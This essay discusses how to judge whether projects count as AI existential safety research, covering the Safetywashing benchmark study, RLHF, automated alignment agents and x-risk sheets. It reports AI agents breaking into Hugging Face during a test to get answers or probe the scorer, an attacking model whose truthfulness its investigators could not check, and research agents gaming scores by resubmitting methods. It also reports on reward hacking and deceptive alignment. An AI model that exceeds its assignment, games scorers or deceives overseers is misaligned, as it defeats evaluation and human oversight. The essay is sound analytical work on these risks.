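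People who studied the same events draw stronger conclusions. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote that compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" (Mother Jones, *We're now relying on AI to police AI*, 2026). Her figure is an expert's impression and shouldn't be read as a probability, since nobody can measure that distance. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

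The evidence also has gaps. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and were not confident they would have noticed if it lied.

The two accounts also differ on what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, whereas OpenAI's technical report emphasises the search for solutions. The difference matters for choosing a remedy, because hiding the answers better would do little about agents that already have an answer and are trying to disguise how they got it.

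OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it classified in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, above High. The level describes what a model could do. It doesn't show that Astra would attack anyone unprompted, that its safeguards would fail, or that humanity could not recover from the worst attack it could make. The evidence of bad behaviour comes from Hugging Face, but mostly concerns an unreleased model without the usual safeguards.

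Nobody has shown that a system in use today could cause an existential catastrophe. But limited ability is no longer enough to rule this out, so any argument that today's systems could not cause one must rest on safeguards, the model's aims and people's ability to recover. This makes the coherent-plan condition easier to meet for some projects. Suppose a researcher wants to train agents to report that a task is impossible instead of looking for a way to cheat. Highly capable systems have already cheated in this way, and developers have an obvious reason to adopt the training. The researcher mainly has to show that it would still work when an agent is stronger and has more to gain from cheating.

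### Collision avoidance

An applicant who wants to stop self-driving cars from hitting cyclists in heavy rain could begin with a comparison from the Future of Life Institute's 2020 podcast interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. Critch observes that a car is safe as long as it stays within certain conditions, such as being on the road and not overheating, and that humanity also has to stay within the conditions it needs to survive. The two problems have some mathematics in common, but they also share it with regulating a room's temperature by thermostat, so the comparison is too general to serve as a plan.

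The applicant can make a more specific case about driving in rain. A car that has learned to drive in dry weather might detect that conditions have changed and pull over. More capable systems will also meet conditions they weren't trained for, so the failure would carry over to them, but the remedy is less certain to. It requires the system to detect the change and then stop, and at Hugging Face some agents noticed that they were outside their assignment and didn't stop. A car can usually wait at the side of the road, but an AI system that manages a country's food supply may have no safe way to pause.

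Critch also thinks that research on coping with changed conditions is "not at all" differentially useful against existential risk, because companies such as Uber, Google and Amazon already have every reason to do it. This is an argument about where to spend money. It doesn't affect whether a project counts, because the definition doesn't require that others are neglecting the problem.

Developing better cameras for wet roads should not count as AI existential safety research. A general method for recognising unfamiliar conditions and handing over control could count if the applicant also planned to test it on agents that would score higher by keeping control.

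A different car project, on how cars from competing companies could cooperate, would have a stronger case. Critch raises this question and notes that a government can set rules for its own roads, but no such authority exists for the whole world. He expects the problem of cooperation between AI systems with different owners to remain neglected, and considers such problems the most likely to kill us. Research on how those systems could keep agreements without a central regulator might count even if every experiment involved cars.

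### Bias in predicting reoffending

Courts use software that predicts reoffending to help make decisions such as whom to release before trial. The software can discriminate because it learns from records of arrests rather than crimes, and police may arrest one group more often than another for the same behaviour. The usual remedy is to adjust the predictions until some measure of error is equal across races. That could save many people from being jailed unjustly, but it has no clear connection to existential catastrophe.

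The applicant could argue that the bias and reward hacking both come from measuring the wrong thing, but the plan fails because its remedy would not prevent reward hacking. Arrests are a poor substitute for crimes, just as points were a poor substitute for winning the boat race. The prediction software only reproduces an error already in the arrest records, however, whereas a reward-hacking system searches for errors to exploit. Correcting a known error in the records would not stop a capable system from finding another.

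ARCHES's statement about fairness and accountability suggests a better plan, in which an applicant could use court software to develop a way for outsiders to audit a system whose owner would prefer to keep it secret. Governments might later use the same kind of audit on AI systems that run large parts of an economy or an army. In the interview, Critch says that many ways of destroying the world would take years and involve many parties interfering with one another, and that work to prevent this is often called ethics.

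To be coherent, the plan would have to account for the fact that a more capable system might recognise an audit and behave better, whereas court software gives the same prediction whether or not anyone is auditing it. The applicant should therefore also test the method on a model that researchers have trained to cheat the auditors. With that step, the project could count as existential safety research, but a project that only equalises error rates should not.

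### Safeguards against misuse in biology

To keep people from using AI to make biological weapons, developers train models to refuse, remove dangerous material from the training data, and monitor conversations. The Institute's definition doesn't mention biology. ARCHES sets aside weapons that people might develop with the help of AI, although Critch and Krueger add that related principles of oversight could address them.

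A project to prevent AI from helping someone design a pandemic that might end civilisation can claim to meet part two of the definition directly, because it targets an existential risk from highly impactful AI. A filter that stops a beginner from poisoning a few people prevents a much smaller harm, so it would need a coherent plan to qualify.

Even a project with the right target has to show that the safeguard would work against people who are determined to defeat it. Suppose it blocks 99% of dangerous requests, and an attacker rewords the same request 300 times. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance, the chance that at least one gets through is

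1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

One answer probably wouldn't be enough to make a virus, and the company might close the account long before the 300th attempt. But a success rate measured on ordinary users would be of very little use for estimating this attacker's chances.

Refusals and monitoring also depend on the developer keeping control of the model. If it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), other people can run the model without monitoring and can often train away its refusals. Removing dangerous material from the training data should last longer. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, point out that language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what their training data contains. A filtering method developed for hate speech might therefore work for biology as well. However, a more capable model could work out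 the missing facts from ordinary textbooks, so the researcher should test whether filtering becomes less effective as models improve. The method would also have to be ready before the first dangerous model's weights were public, since nobody can recall them.

Research on safeguards that would hold against skilled attackers and stronger models should count. Of the three cases, this one qualifies most clearly because the researcher doesn't need to explain how a small harm could become an existential one. Adjusting one product's filter to block fewer harmless questions about biology should not count.

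### Two papers with the same experiments

Harding and Kirk-Giannini object to this way of classifying research, as part of a wider argument against separating catastrophic risks from other harms. They argue that to connect an experiment on a present-day system to future catastrophes, a researcher must also assume that present-day and future systems are similar enough for the lessons to carry over. For example, a way of overseeing models that only write text would have to work on other kinds of model. This assumption is separate from the experiment's findings, so two papers could report similar experiments and only one would count, because only one mentioned future systems. The people who add the assumption will be those who already believe that AI safety is about future catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this gatekeeping and expect it to make the field less effective at reducing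 harm.

The history of reward hacking partly supports them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others, made reward hacking one of its main topics. Critch remarks in the interview that someone who finds existential risk ridiculous could happily read the paper as a discussion of robots that knock over vases. A reviewer who looked only for statements about extinction would have rejected it and missed research on the failure that later helped cause the Hugging Face attack.

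The best reply is that the extra premise is a claim about the world, so people can check it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini concede that its plausibility varies from case to case. If so, readers learn something from a good defense of the premise that they would not learn from the other paper. They learn nothing extra from a mere mention of superintelligence in an introduction, so a paper should get no credit for including one.

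Researchers can partly check whether a method will work on far more capable systems by testing it on existing models of different strengths. Suppose a monitoring method misses 2% of violations by an old model, 4% by its successor, 8% by the next and 16% by the newest. A reviewer would have good reason to doubt that it will work on far more capable systems. If it missed about 2% every time, the claim that it will work would be more believable but still unproven, because a future model might be the first to realise that it was being monitored.

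This reply doesn't fully answer the complaint about gatekeeping. Researchers in the field will know to discuss generalisation, while equally good researchers elsewhere may not. A funder can reduce the unfairness by asking every applicant the same questions about the failure, the remedy and the timing. The answers might show that two applicants with the same first experiment have very different plans, one to repeat it on stronger models and the other to build it into a product. The funder would then have a good reason to treat them differently, because it is paying for what they do next.

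It makes less sense for someone counting finished papers to rely on what each author chose to mention. Under part two, the argument that a paper's problem is important can come from someone else. If such an argument covers both papers and their experiments are equally good, both should count.

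## Telling safety progress from gains in general capability

Making AI systems more competent in general does not automatically count as existential safety research under the Future of Life Institute's definition. This criterion is easy to apply to a project that aims only to raise mathematics scores, but much harder to apply to one that makes a model both safer and more capable, as many improvements do.

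Hendrycks and Mazeika use "general capabilities" to mean things like accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning, and making good decisions over many steps. Gains in these abilities can help or harm safety. A more capable AI agent in charge of a company's servers is less likely to delete a database by accident, but it is better at breaking into someone else's servers. Hendrycks and Mazeika compare this to people, who can be knowledgeable and quick-witted without being honest or kind.

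Research aimed at general capability can also improve safety, and vice versa. Pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of general data before it specialises, makes models more accurate and also helps with several safety goals. People often study truthfulness for the sake of safety, but one way to make a model more truthful is to make it more accurate, which most AI researchers are already trying to do. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore advise safety researchers to concentrate on the other parts of truthfulness, which are honesty and calibration (how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right).

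### Reporting safety and capability together

Hendrycks and Mazeika use the term "capabilities externality" for a gain in general capabilities that is a side effect of safety work. Suppose a model scores 60 on both a safety test and a test of general ability. One researcher raises the safety score to 70 and leaves general ability at 60. Another raises both scores to 75. The first researcher has made the clearer contribution to safety. The second model has the better safety score, but it may not be the safer system, because its extra ability could also make it more dangerous.

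They propose that researchers measure a method's effect on both a safety goal and a standard capability test, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The aim is to improve the balance between the two, which they loosely call a safety-capabilities ratio. More cautious researchers would try to avoid raising general capabilities at all.

Their example is anomaly detection, noticing inputs unlike those a model was trained on so that the system can alert an operator or stop. They plotted the accuracy of image classifiers against how well the classifiers detected anomalies. The more accurate ordinary classifiers were also better at detecting anomalies. Someone could therefore train a more accurate classifier and report that it detects anomalies better, without doing more for safety than ordinary progress would have. But the plot also shows that methods can improve detection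 without a substantial gain in accuracy. It is therefore useful to compare a model's anomaly detection with the default for models of the same accuracy.

One objection is that some safety problems appear only in more capable systems, so safety researchers have to help build them. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that existing systems offer plenty of neglected problems, and that the rest of the field will advance capabilities anyway. Another objection is that a well-meaning team should race ahead of less careful competitors. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that any team could reliably keep a large lead, and think the resources spent on racing might do more good in safety research.

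They also discuss the worry that safety work could create a false sense of security and lead companies to release models earlier. Neither of their measurements would detect this. For example, a method that stops a chatbot from insulting customers might add nothing to its general ability and still be the reason a company decides to release it.

A project that meets part two of the definition can still qualify if it has a capabilities externality, but the externality counts against it when a funder compares it with other projects.

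### The safetywashing study

Researchers can report a safety measure and a capability measure separately only if the two tests measure different things. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether common safety benchmarks measure something different from general capabilities in their paper *Safetywashing*. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in general capabilities as progress in safety.

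They began with 27 base models, which are trained to predict text, and 26 chat models, which are trained further to follow instructions. They put the models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense, into a benchmark matrix, a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They then rescaled every column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that benchmarks with more widely spread scores wouldn't count for more.

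They then calculated the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. A model's capability score is its value on this combination. This score captured 78.3% of the variation among base models and 70.8% among chat models.

Finally, they compared the capability scores with the results of each safety benchmark, reversing scales where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model. They used Spearman's correlation, which depends only on how the models rank. It is 100% if the capability and safety rankings are the same, 0% if they are unrelated, and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

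An invented example with five models and two capability tests shows how this works.

| Model | Maths | Reading | Capability score | Truthfulness | Attacks resisted | Flattery avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | −1.87 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| B | 30 | 60 | −0.58 | 45 | 80 | 80 |
| C | 50 | 50 | −0.50 | 40 | 50 | 85 |
| D | 60 | 70 | 0.79 | 55 | 70 | 60 |
| E | 90 | 80 | 2.15 | 70 | 65 | 50 |

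With only two capability tests that rise together, the first principal component gives them equal weight. Model A is 1.225 standard deviations below average in maths and 1.414 below in reading, so its capability score is (−1.225 − 1.414) ÷ √2 = −1.87. The formula for Spearman's correlation, when no models tie, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's rank on capability and its rank on the safety test. On truthfulness, only B and C change places, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. For attacks resisted, Σd² is 18 and the correlation is 10%. For flattery avoided, it is −90%. A company that replaced model A with model E could advertise a big improvement in truthfulness without having done any work on truthfulness.

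Ren and colleagues treat a correlation below 40% as low. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 81.5% between the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests. Pairs of their capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%. The table gives some of their results for chat models.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
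| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Rejecting common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving good answers in a conversation, as judged by a language model | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Giving answers that users prefer to another model's | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
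| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| GCG | Resisting requests with a machine-written string of text that attacks the model | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI, power | Not seeking power in text adventure games | −46.1% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" found that around half of the safety benchmarks it covered were closely tied to general capability. Many also correlated with the amount of computing power used in training. For MT-Bench that correlation was 79.8%, so training a model with more computing power tends to raise its "alignment" score.

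The negative correlations may matter more for choosing research, because they show which problems got worse as models improved. More capable chat models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. The negative correlation for biological weapons is almost inevitable, since the benchmark counts dangerous knowledge against a model and more capable models know more. But this scoring also makes it hard to present a bigger model as a safer one.

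Small choices in a benchmark's design can greatly change how its scores correlate with general capability. BBQ, a test of social bias, has one set of questions that omits the information needed to answer and another that includes it. The correlation was −37.3% for the first set and 76.8% for the second, which is largely a reading test. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for using the second set as a safety metric. On TruthfulQA, the correlation fell from 81.2% to 32.8% when models wrote their own answers and a judge checked only whether they were true. But a model can pass that check by declining to comment. When answers also had to be informative, the correlation was 72.9%.

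Ren and colleagues conclude that people cannot reliably tell by argument alone which benchmarks are distinct from capability, and they sensibly recommend that anyone who proposes a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. They also call alignment theory "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding research, but their evidence doesn't establish this. Their alignment benchmarks measure whether people or models like the answers. Someone who fears that an AI system will please its users while hiding its real aims would not expect these benchmarks to reveal the danger.

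### What the correlations leave open

A low correlation with general capability does not show that a safety benchmark is good. A test that gave each model a random score would have a correlation near zero and measure nothing. When models' scores are nearly the same, their order can also depend on trivial differences. Ren and colleagues found that most models scored around 100% on MoralChoice, a test of moral beliefs, so its correlation of 46.7% for chat models is not very informative.

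The 40% cutoff is imprecise. With 26 chat models, a measured correlation of 40% is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0% to 70%, at 95% confidence. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because this range assumes the models are independent and eight of them belong to one family, Qwen1.5.

The results are also limited to models available in 2024. All models in the main analysis had publicly available weights, and the most capable chat models were Mixtral 8x22B and Llama-3 70B. Training can change the correlations greatly. For resistance to human-written jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), the correlation was −79.2% among base models but −31.4% among chat models. Ren and colleagues recommend reassessing benchmarks regularly as training methods change, so a reviewer in 2026 should not treat their figures as a permanent list of good and bad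 benchmarks.

A property that improves with capability may still deserve research. Ren and colleagues argue that such a property will probably improve anyway as models become more capable, so safety researchers should often work on something else. But the property might not improve soon enough. If a dangerous failure occurs in 8% of cases and the rate halves with each generation of models, it takes three generations to reach 1%. Researchers who could reach 1% now would prevent many failures in the meantime, and the target in part two of the definition is far lower than 1%.

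The most important limit for judging a single project is that a correlation across models doesn't show what one method does. Ren and colleagues' own results on calibration illustrate this. A common measure of calibration is the Brier score, for which lower is better. If a model always states the same confidence c and is right a share p of the time, its score is

(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term measures calibration. A model that is right 60% of the time and always says 60% is perfectly calibrated but scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is right 95% of the time and always says 85% is worse calibrated but scores 0.01 + 0.0475 = 0.0575, which is far better. Across chat models, good Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. The correlation was only 20.1% for RMS calibration error, which leaves out the second term.

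Suppose a researcher trains the 95%-accurate model to give 95% as its confidence, without changing any of its answers. The Brier score improves from 0.0575 to 0.0475, entirely because of better calibration. A benchmark that is misleading for comparing different models can therefore still measure a safety method well if the researcher tests the method on a single model and checks that its general ability hasn't changed.

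Ren and colleagues accept that controlling for capability works but don't trust researchers to keep doing it. They say that early work on robustness to corrupted images used measures that controlled for capability, and that later researchers moved away from them. This is a good reason to prefer benchmarks that control for capability by design. But a grant reviewer can require researchers to control for it, and Hendrycks and Mazeika's x-risk sheet also includes questions for authors about effects on capability.

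### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known case of alignment research that may have sped up AI progress in general. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training rewards the original model for answers the second model rates highly. Paul Christiano was the first author of the 2017 paper that prototyped the method.

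Hendrycks and Mazeika object that users prefer smarter models, so training a model on users' preferences about summaries or computer code is partly training it to be more intelligent. They would prefer that researchers model more lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge. The high correlations for MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena fit this objection but don't prove it, because they compare different models, not the same model before and after RLHF. Ren and colleagues also found that some of the best base models beat many chat models on MT-Bench, so much of the ability it measures comes from earlier training.

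In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on RLHF between 2017 and 2020 and rejected arguments that its overall effect was negative. But he thought that alignment research should address real alignment problems, and that people should not vaguely equate progress in RLHF with progress in alignment. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* quotes him calling RLHF a "basic solution" that would make it easier to work on harder problems, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge.

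Much of the dispute is about ChatGPT, which used RLHF. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a critic called ChatGPT by far the most successful AI product to date and suggested that it might have led to $10 billion of investment. An estimate in the same discussion put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, of which $10 billion would be 2% to 5%. Both figures are guesses, and it is unclear how much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF. One commenter thought that earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were much weaker.

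The effect of safety research also depends on what would have happened without it. Another commenter thought RLHF would probably have been used even without safety researchers, because the team that built ChatGPT would have found the same method or something equally good. If so, safety researchers' work on RLHF added little to capabilities, but its safety benefit was probably smaller too, because other people would have supplied the basic solution that later alignment research could build on.

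Critics also argue that RLHF could produce a more dangerous kind of model. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* says that reinforcement learning makes a system more goal-directed, and retells Christiano's story of an OpenAI model that was rewarded for positive sentiment. The model learned to treat wedding parties as the most positive subject and wrote about them whatever the prompt. This shows that training can push a model too far towards one target, but it is weak evidence that RLHF produces models with dangerous long-term goals.

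Under the definition, Christiano's early work has a good claim to count because it was part of a plan to develop stronger methods of oversight. The plan's later steps have proved difficult. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) say in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that existing methods such as debate still have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that share the same weaknesses. That doesn't disqualify the early work, since a coherent plan can still fail. A project that uses RLHF only to make a company's assistant more popular has no such plan and should not count.

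### AI systems that do alignment research

AI systems can now do some alignment research. The skills this requires, such as reading papers, writing training code and interpreting experiments, are equally useful for making AI more capable.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned AI agents to work on ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, where Chen and Kirchner work. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again.

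The score for each safety benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved. For example, a model that rose from 40% to 70% had closed half of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five benchmarks by taking their geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. This prevented agents from succeeding by improving only on the easiest benchmark.

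For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was uneven, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so benefited from luck. Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison.

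Their capability check does only half of what Hendrycks and Mazeika ask for, because it rejects a method that clearly makes the model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, but not one that makes the model better. It is also coarse, since a method usually fails only if a score drops by more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. Even so, the published scores show no sign of a large general gain. Performance at following instructions fell for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, including deception and hallucination, although the drops were within the margin of error. If anything, these methods seem to have reduced capability somewhat, but Chen and colleagues note that they did not measure every ability.

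The larger capabilities externality could come from the agents that do the research. With mathematics benchmarks instead of deception benchmarks, they might find ways to make models better at mathematics. Chen and colleagues did not test this, but they worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get.

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute explain that progress is harder to measure in alignment research than in capabilities research. A capabilities researcher can usually measure what she wants to improve. An alignment researcher cannot safely release a powerful system to see whether it acts against people, so she has to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and judge what the results imply. Suppose agents do easily measured work ten times as fast as people and don't speed up anything else. If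 such work makes up 90% of capabilities research and 50% of alignment research, capabilities research becomes about 5.3 times as fast and alignment research only 1.8 times. These shares are invented to illustrate how agents could speed up both fields and still leave safety further behind.

Automated research could also give people false confidence. Bowkis and colleagues argue that if agents learn from human approval, the errors that remain will tend to be those that human reviewers miss. Agents that share training are also likely to make the same mistakes, so ten papers that each conclude a new model is safe could all be wrong for the same reason.

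Chen and colleagues looked for deliberate cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. Most often, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods they reported as best involved cheating. However, Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed suspected cases, so the check could miss any cheating that the model fails to recognize. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

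Chen and colleagues also ran an early test of whether a model can help align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 and, with only about 2,400 examples, raised its alignment score to 65%. The released model scored 72%. But the two models were almost equally capable on the index they used, at 156 and 158, so the test shows little about aligning a much stronger successor. Claude Sonnet 5 was also optimising for the same kind of automated audit that produced the final score.

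Using agents to reduce deception could qualify under part two of the definition. A project to make agents better at AI research in general would need a plan explaining why it would help alignment more than capabilities. Work on judgements that are hard to check has a stronger case. Bowkis and colleagues suggest, for example, hiding errors in a collection of papers and testing whether reviewers with AI assistance can find them. Better judgement would probably help agents with capabilities research too, so the applicant should measure how much the same agents speed up both alignment and capabilities research.

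## Assessing a single project in writing

A colleague can't check a verdict of "qualifies" or "does not qualify" without knowing which catastrophe the reviewer had in mind, how the project would help prevent it, and what evidence would change the verdict. Hendrycks and Mazeika's x-risk sheet is a form for recording this. They designed it for researchers to complete about their own papers, but a reviewer can use the same questions.

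Seven of the sheet's 15 questions require a written answer, and the other eight are checkboxes. A tick marks a possible weakness, but a blank box is harder to interpret because authors also leave it blank when the question doesn't apply. The sheet has no pass mark, and Hendrycks and Mazeika warn on it that no single answer decides whether a project is relevant to existential risk.

### What each group of questions is for

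| Questions | What the authors state | What the answers can expose |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2. Overview and direct effects | How the work reduces existential risk, and which hazards or failures it affects | A project with no pathway to a catastrophe |
| 3. Diffuse effects | Which background factors it improves, such as safety culture or the cost of safety features | Benefits that a search for direct effects would miss |
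| 4. What is at stake | A future scenario in which the research prevents a sudden, large-scale loss of life or is otherwise very beneficial | Useful work that could not prevent a catastrophe |
| 5–7. Fragility, difficulty and dependence on people | Whether the results rest on strong assumptions or weak models, whether any system could greatly outperform humans at the task, and whether the method relies on human skill | Results that will not carry over to advanced AI |
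| 8. Competitive pressure | Whether the approach sacrifices general capability or economic value | A method that companies will not use unless regulation requires it |
| 9–14. Balance with capabilities | Why the work helps safety more than general capability, and how it could do harm | Capabilities research presented as safety research |
| 15. Other | Remaining clarifications and uncertainties | Doubts that the other answers left out |

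For the overview, Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that authors anticipate objections or state what would change their minds. A reviewer should insist on the second, since it is the easiest to leave out and the most useful to a colleague who disagrees.

Question 4 is a poor match for the Future of Life Institute's definition. The question begins with sudden deaths, but on most readings of that definition, a permanent loss of human control would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. The alternative wording about a "highly beneficial" scenario allows for such cases, but it also allows for benefits unrelated to existential risk, such as a cure for baldness. A reviewer using the Institute's definition could instead ask which permanent loss the research would help prevent.

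Authors tick the box for question 6 if it is implausible that any practical system could ever do the task much better than humans. In that case, a future human-level AI could do the task about as well as any practical system, and might make today's specialised methods obsolete. Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to notice this before spending years on such a method.

Question 7 covers methods that depend on hand-designed features, which have tended to lose out to general methods with more computing power. It also covers methods that depend on people not making mistakes. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite Gilb's law: "Any system which depends on human reliability is unreliable." A strict reader would tick this box for almost every kind of human oversight, but Hendrycks and Mazeika read the question more narrowly in their example sheet for Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games that test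 whether AI agents behave morally. They left the box blank, even though people had labelled the actions in every game, because the agents don't rely on people while running.

The Jiminy Cricket sheet also shows why written answers are more informative than tick boxes. Question 10 is about how the work speeds up general capabilities or brings an existential risk closer. In its answer, the team discloses that it modified a popular software library to generate text more efficiently from GPT-2, an early language model. The team didn't tick the box for general capabilities, on the grounds that other tools already gave similar speedups. A reader who disagrees can use these facts to argue that it should have.

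### The sheet for adversarial training

Hendrycks and Mazeika include five completed sheets. One covers *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, an influential paper by other researchers. The sheet's answers still refer to the paper as "this work", as if the paper's own team had written them.

The paper deals with a weakness of image classifiers. An attacker can make a classifier misidentify a photograph by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. In adversarial training, an algorithm searches for the most damaging small changes during training, and the classifier learns to give the right answer despite them.

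The connection to existential risk is reward hacking. Developers often train AI systems on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, such as a second model that scores the system's actions. A scoring model that resisted attacks would be harder for the system to fool. The sheet also lists diffuse benefits, including more reliable monitoring tools and a standard measure that helped a research field grow.

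Hendrycks and Mazeika admit that the method's idea of a small change may not be relevant to proxies, but suggest that adversarial training could still work for proxies "given a suitable distance metric". For a photograph, a change is small if no pixel changes by much. There is no obvious equivalent for the actions of an AI system that runs a company, and nothing would limit such a system to small changes. Much of the case for existential safety therefore depends on a metric that nobody had supplied. A project could fill this gap by using adversarial training on a scoring model, letting an AI system optimise against it, and checking whether people still agreed with the scores.

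The method's main drawback, recorded openly in the sheet, is that it lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and raises training costs considerably. This counts in the method's favor in one group of questions, because it is good evidence that the work does not advance capabilities by stealth. It counts against the method in another group and explains the tick under competitive pressure. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that most real-world image classification does without adversarial training.

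Some invented numbers show why a company might refuse. Suppose an ordinary classifier is right about 95% of normal images and none of the attacked ones, while an adversarially trained classifier gets 87% and 50%. If s is the share of images that attackers have altered, the second classifier makes fewer mistakes only when

0.87(1 − s) + 0.50s > 0.95(1 − s)

which means that s must be above about 14%. Few companies face that many attacks. For an AI system that is optimising against a proxy, however, s could be close to 100%, because the search for flaws never stops. The method could be a bad choice for sorting holiday photographs and a good one for supervising a powerful AI system, if the missing distance metric existed.

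The only other tick, for question 6, has no explanation on the sheet, but people are rarely fooled by such tiny changes, so there may be little room to outperform them. Under question 10, Hendrycks and Mazeika mention that other researchers had used adversarial training to improve language models in general. They left the capabilities boxes blank because they considered this a one-off improvement that the original paper had not made.

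### Direct and diffuse effects

An effect is direct if the work makes a particular failure less likely, for example by stopping an AI system from gaming its proxy objective. It is diffuse if the work improves the conditions in which people build and run AI systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika include both because they think it is simplistic to expect every project to reduce risk directly.

Hendrycks and Mazeika draw their argument from the study of industrial accidents. Older methods trace an accident back through a chain of events to a "root cause". Complex systems have feedback loops and several causes acting at once, so investigators often learn more by asking how various factors contributed. If reviewers demanded a direct link from each project to a failure, they would favour projects that fit a simple chain and exclude those with broad, indirect effects. Hendrycks and Mazeika quote the safety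 engineer Nancy Leveson's view that safety culture is the most important thing to fix to prevent future accidents.

The Hugging Face break-in supports them, because OpenAI's staff had an early warning and let the test continue. Research on how people decide whether to act on warnings might have helped, even though it would not have identified the break-in as the failure to prevent.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also use a simple equation from risk analysis:

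risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

A chemical plant can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous substances, reduce exposure by moving away from towns, or reduce vulnerability by giving its workers protective clothing. The multiplication sign only indicates that these factors interact. But if they did multiply, a better safety culture that lowered each of them by 10% would lower the total risk by about 27%, because 0.9³ is about 0.73. Eliminating one failure that accounted for a fifth of the risk would lower it by only 20%. However, it is difficult to show that the change in culture would lower all three factors.

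The same breadth makes it easy to claim diffuse effects. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) comes with an x-risk sheet that presents AI forecasting as a way to improve decisions in institutions, which would lower the risk of conflict and so reduce the pressure to turn AI into a weapon. Each step is believable, but the same reasoning would apply to a better search engine, a good newspaper or a statistics course for civil servants, and hardly anyone would call those AI existential safety research.

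A sheet in an appendix lets critics challenge a weak argument that researchers could otherwise make to a funder in private. This is a good reason to publish sheets, but it doesn't help a reviewer decide whether the forecasting paper should count.

A more useful standard, proposed in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, is that an assessment of existential risk should connect an AI system's capabilities to a particular deployment, identify a plausible way for things to go wrong, and examine the consequences. A reviewer can adapt this to diffuse effects by asking who would use the results, what they would do differently, and which kind of harm would become less likely. A project that cut an AI company's false alarms from 1,000 a day to 50 would pass, because staff could investigate every alarm instead of ignoring most of them. The forecasting team would have to name a type of decision, such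 as whether to give an AI system control over weapons, and offer evidence that forecasts influence it.

This is less demanding than the rule Hendrycks and Mazeika reject, because it requires a link to a change in what people do, not to a particular failure. It would still exclude some valuable work whose users nobody can foresee. A reviewer could make an exception for basic research, but should then record it as one.

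Diffuse effects can also be harmful. *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on reading and steering what goes on inside a neural network, concedes in its sheet that the work might make people worry less about deceptive alignment, in which a system only pretends to share its developers' goals. Companies or countries might then race harder to build AI. A reviewer who gives one project credit for improving safety culture must be willing to mark another down for encouraging complacency, even though nobody can measure either effect well.

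### A worked example

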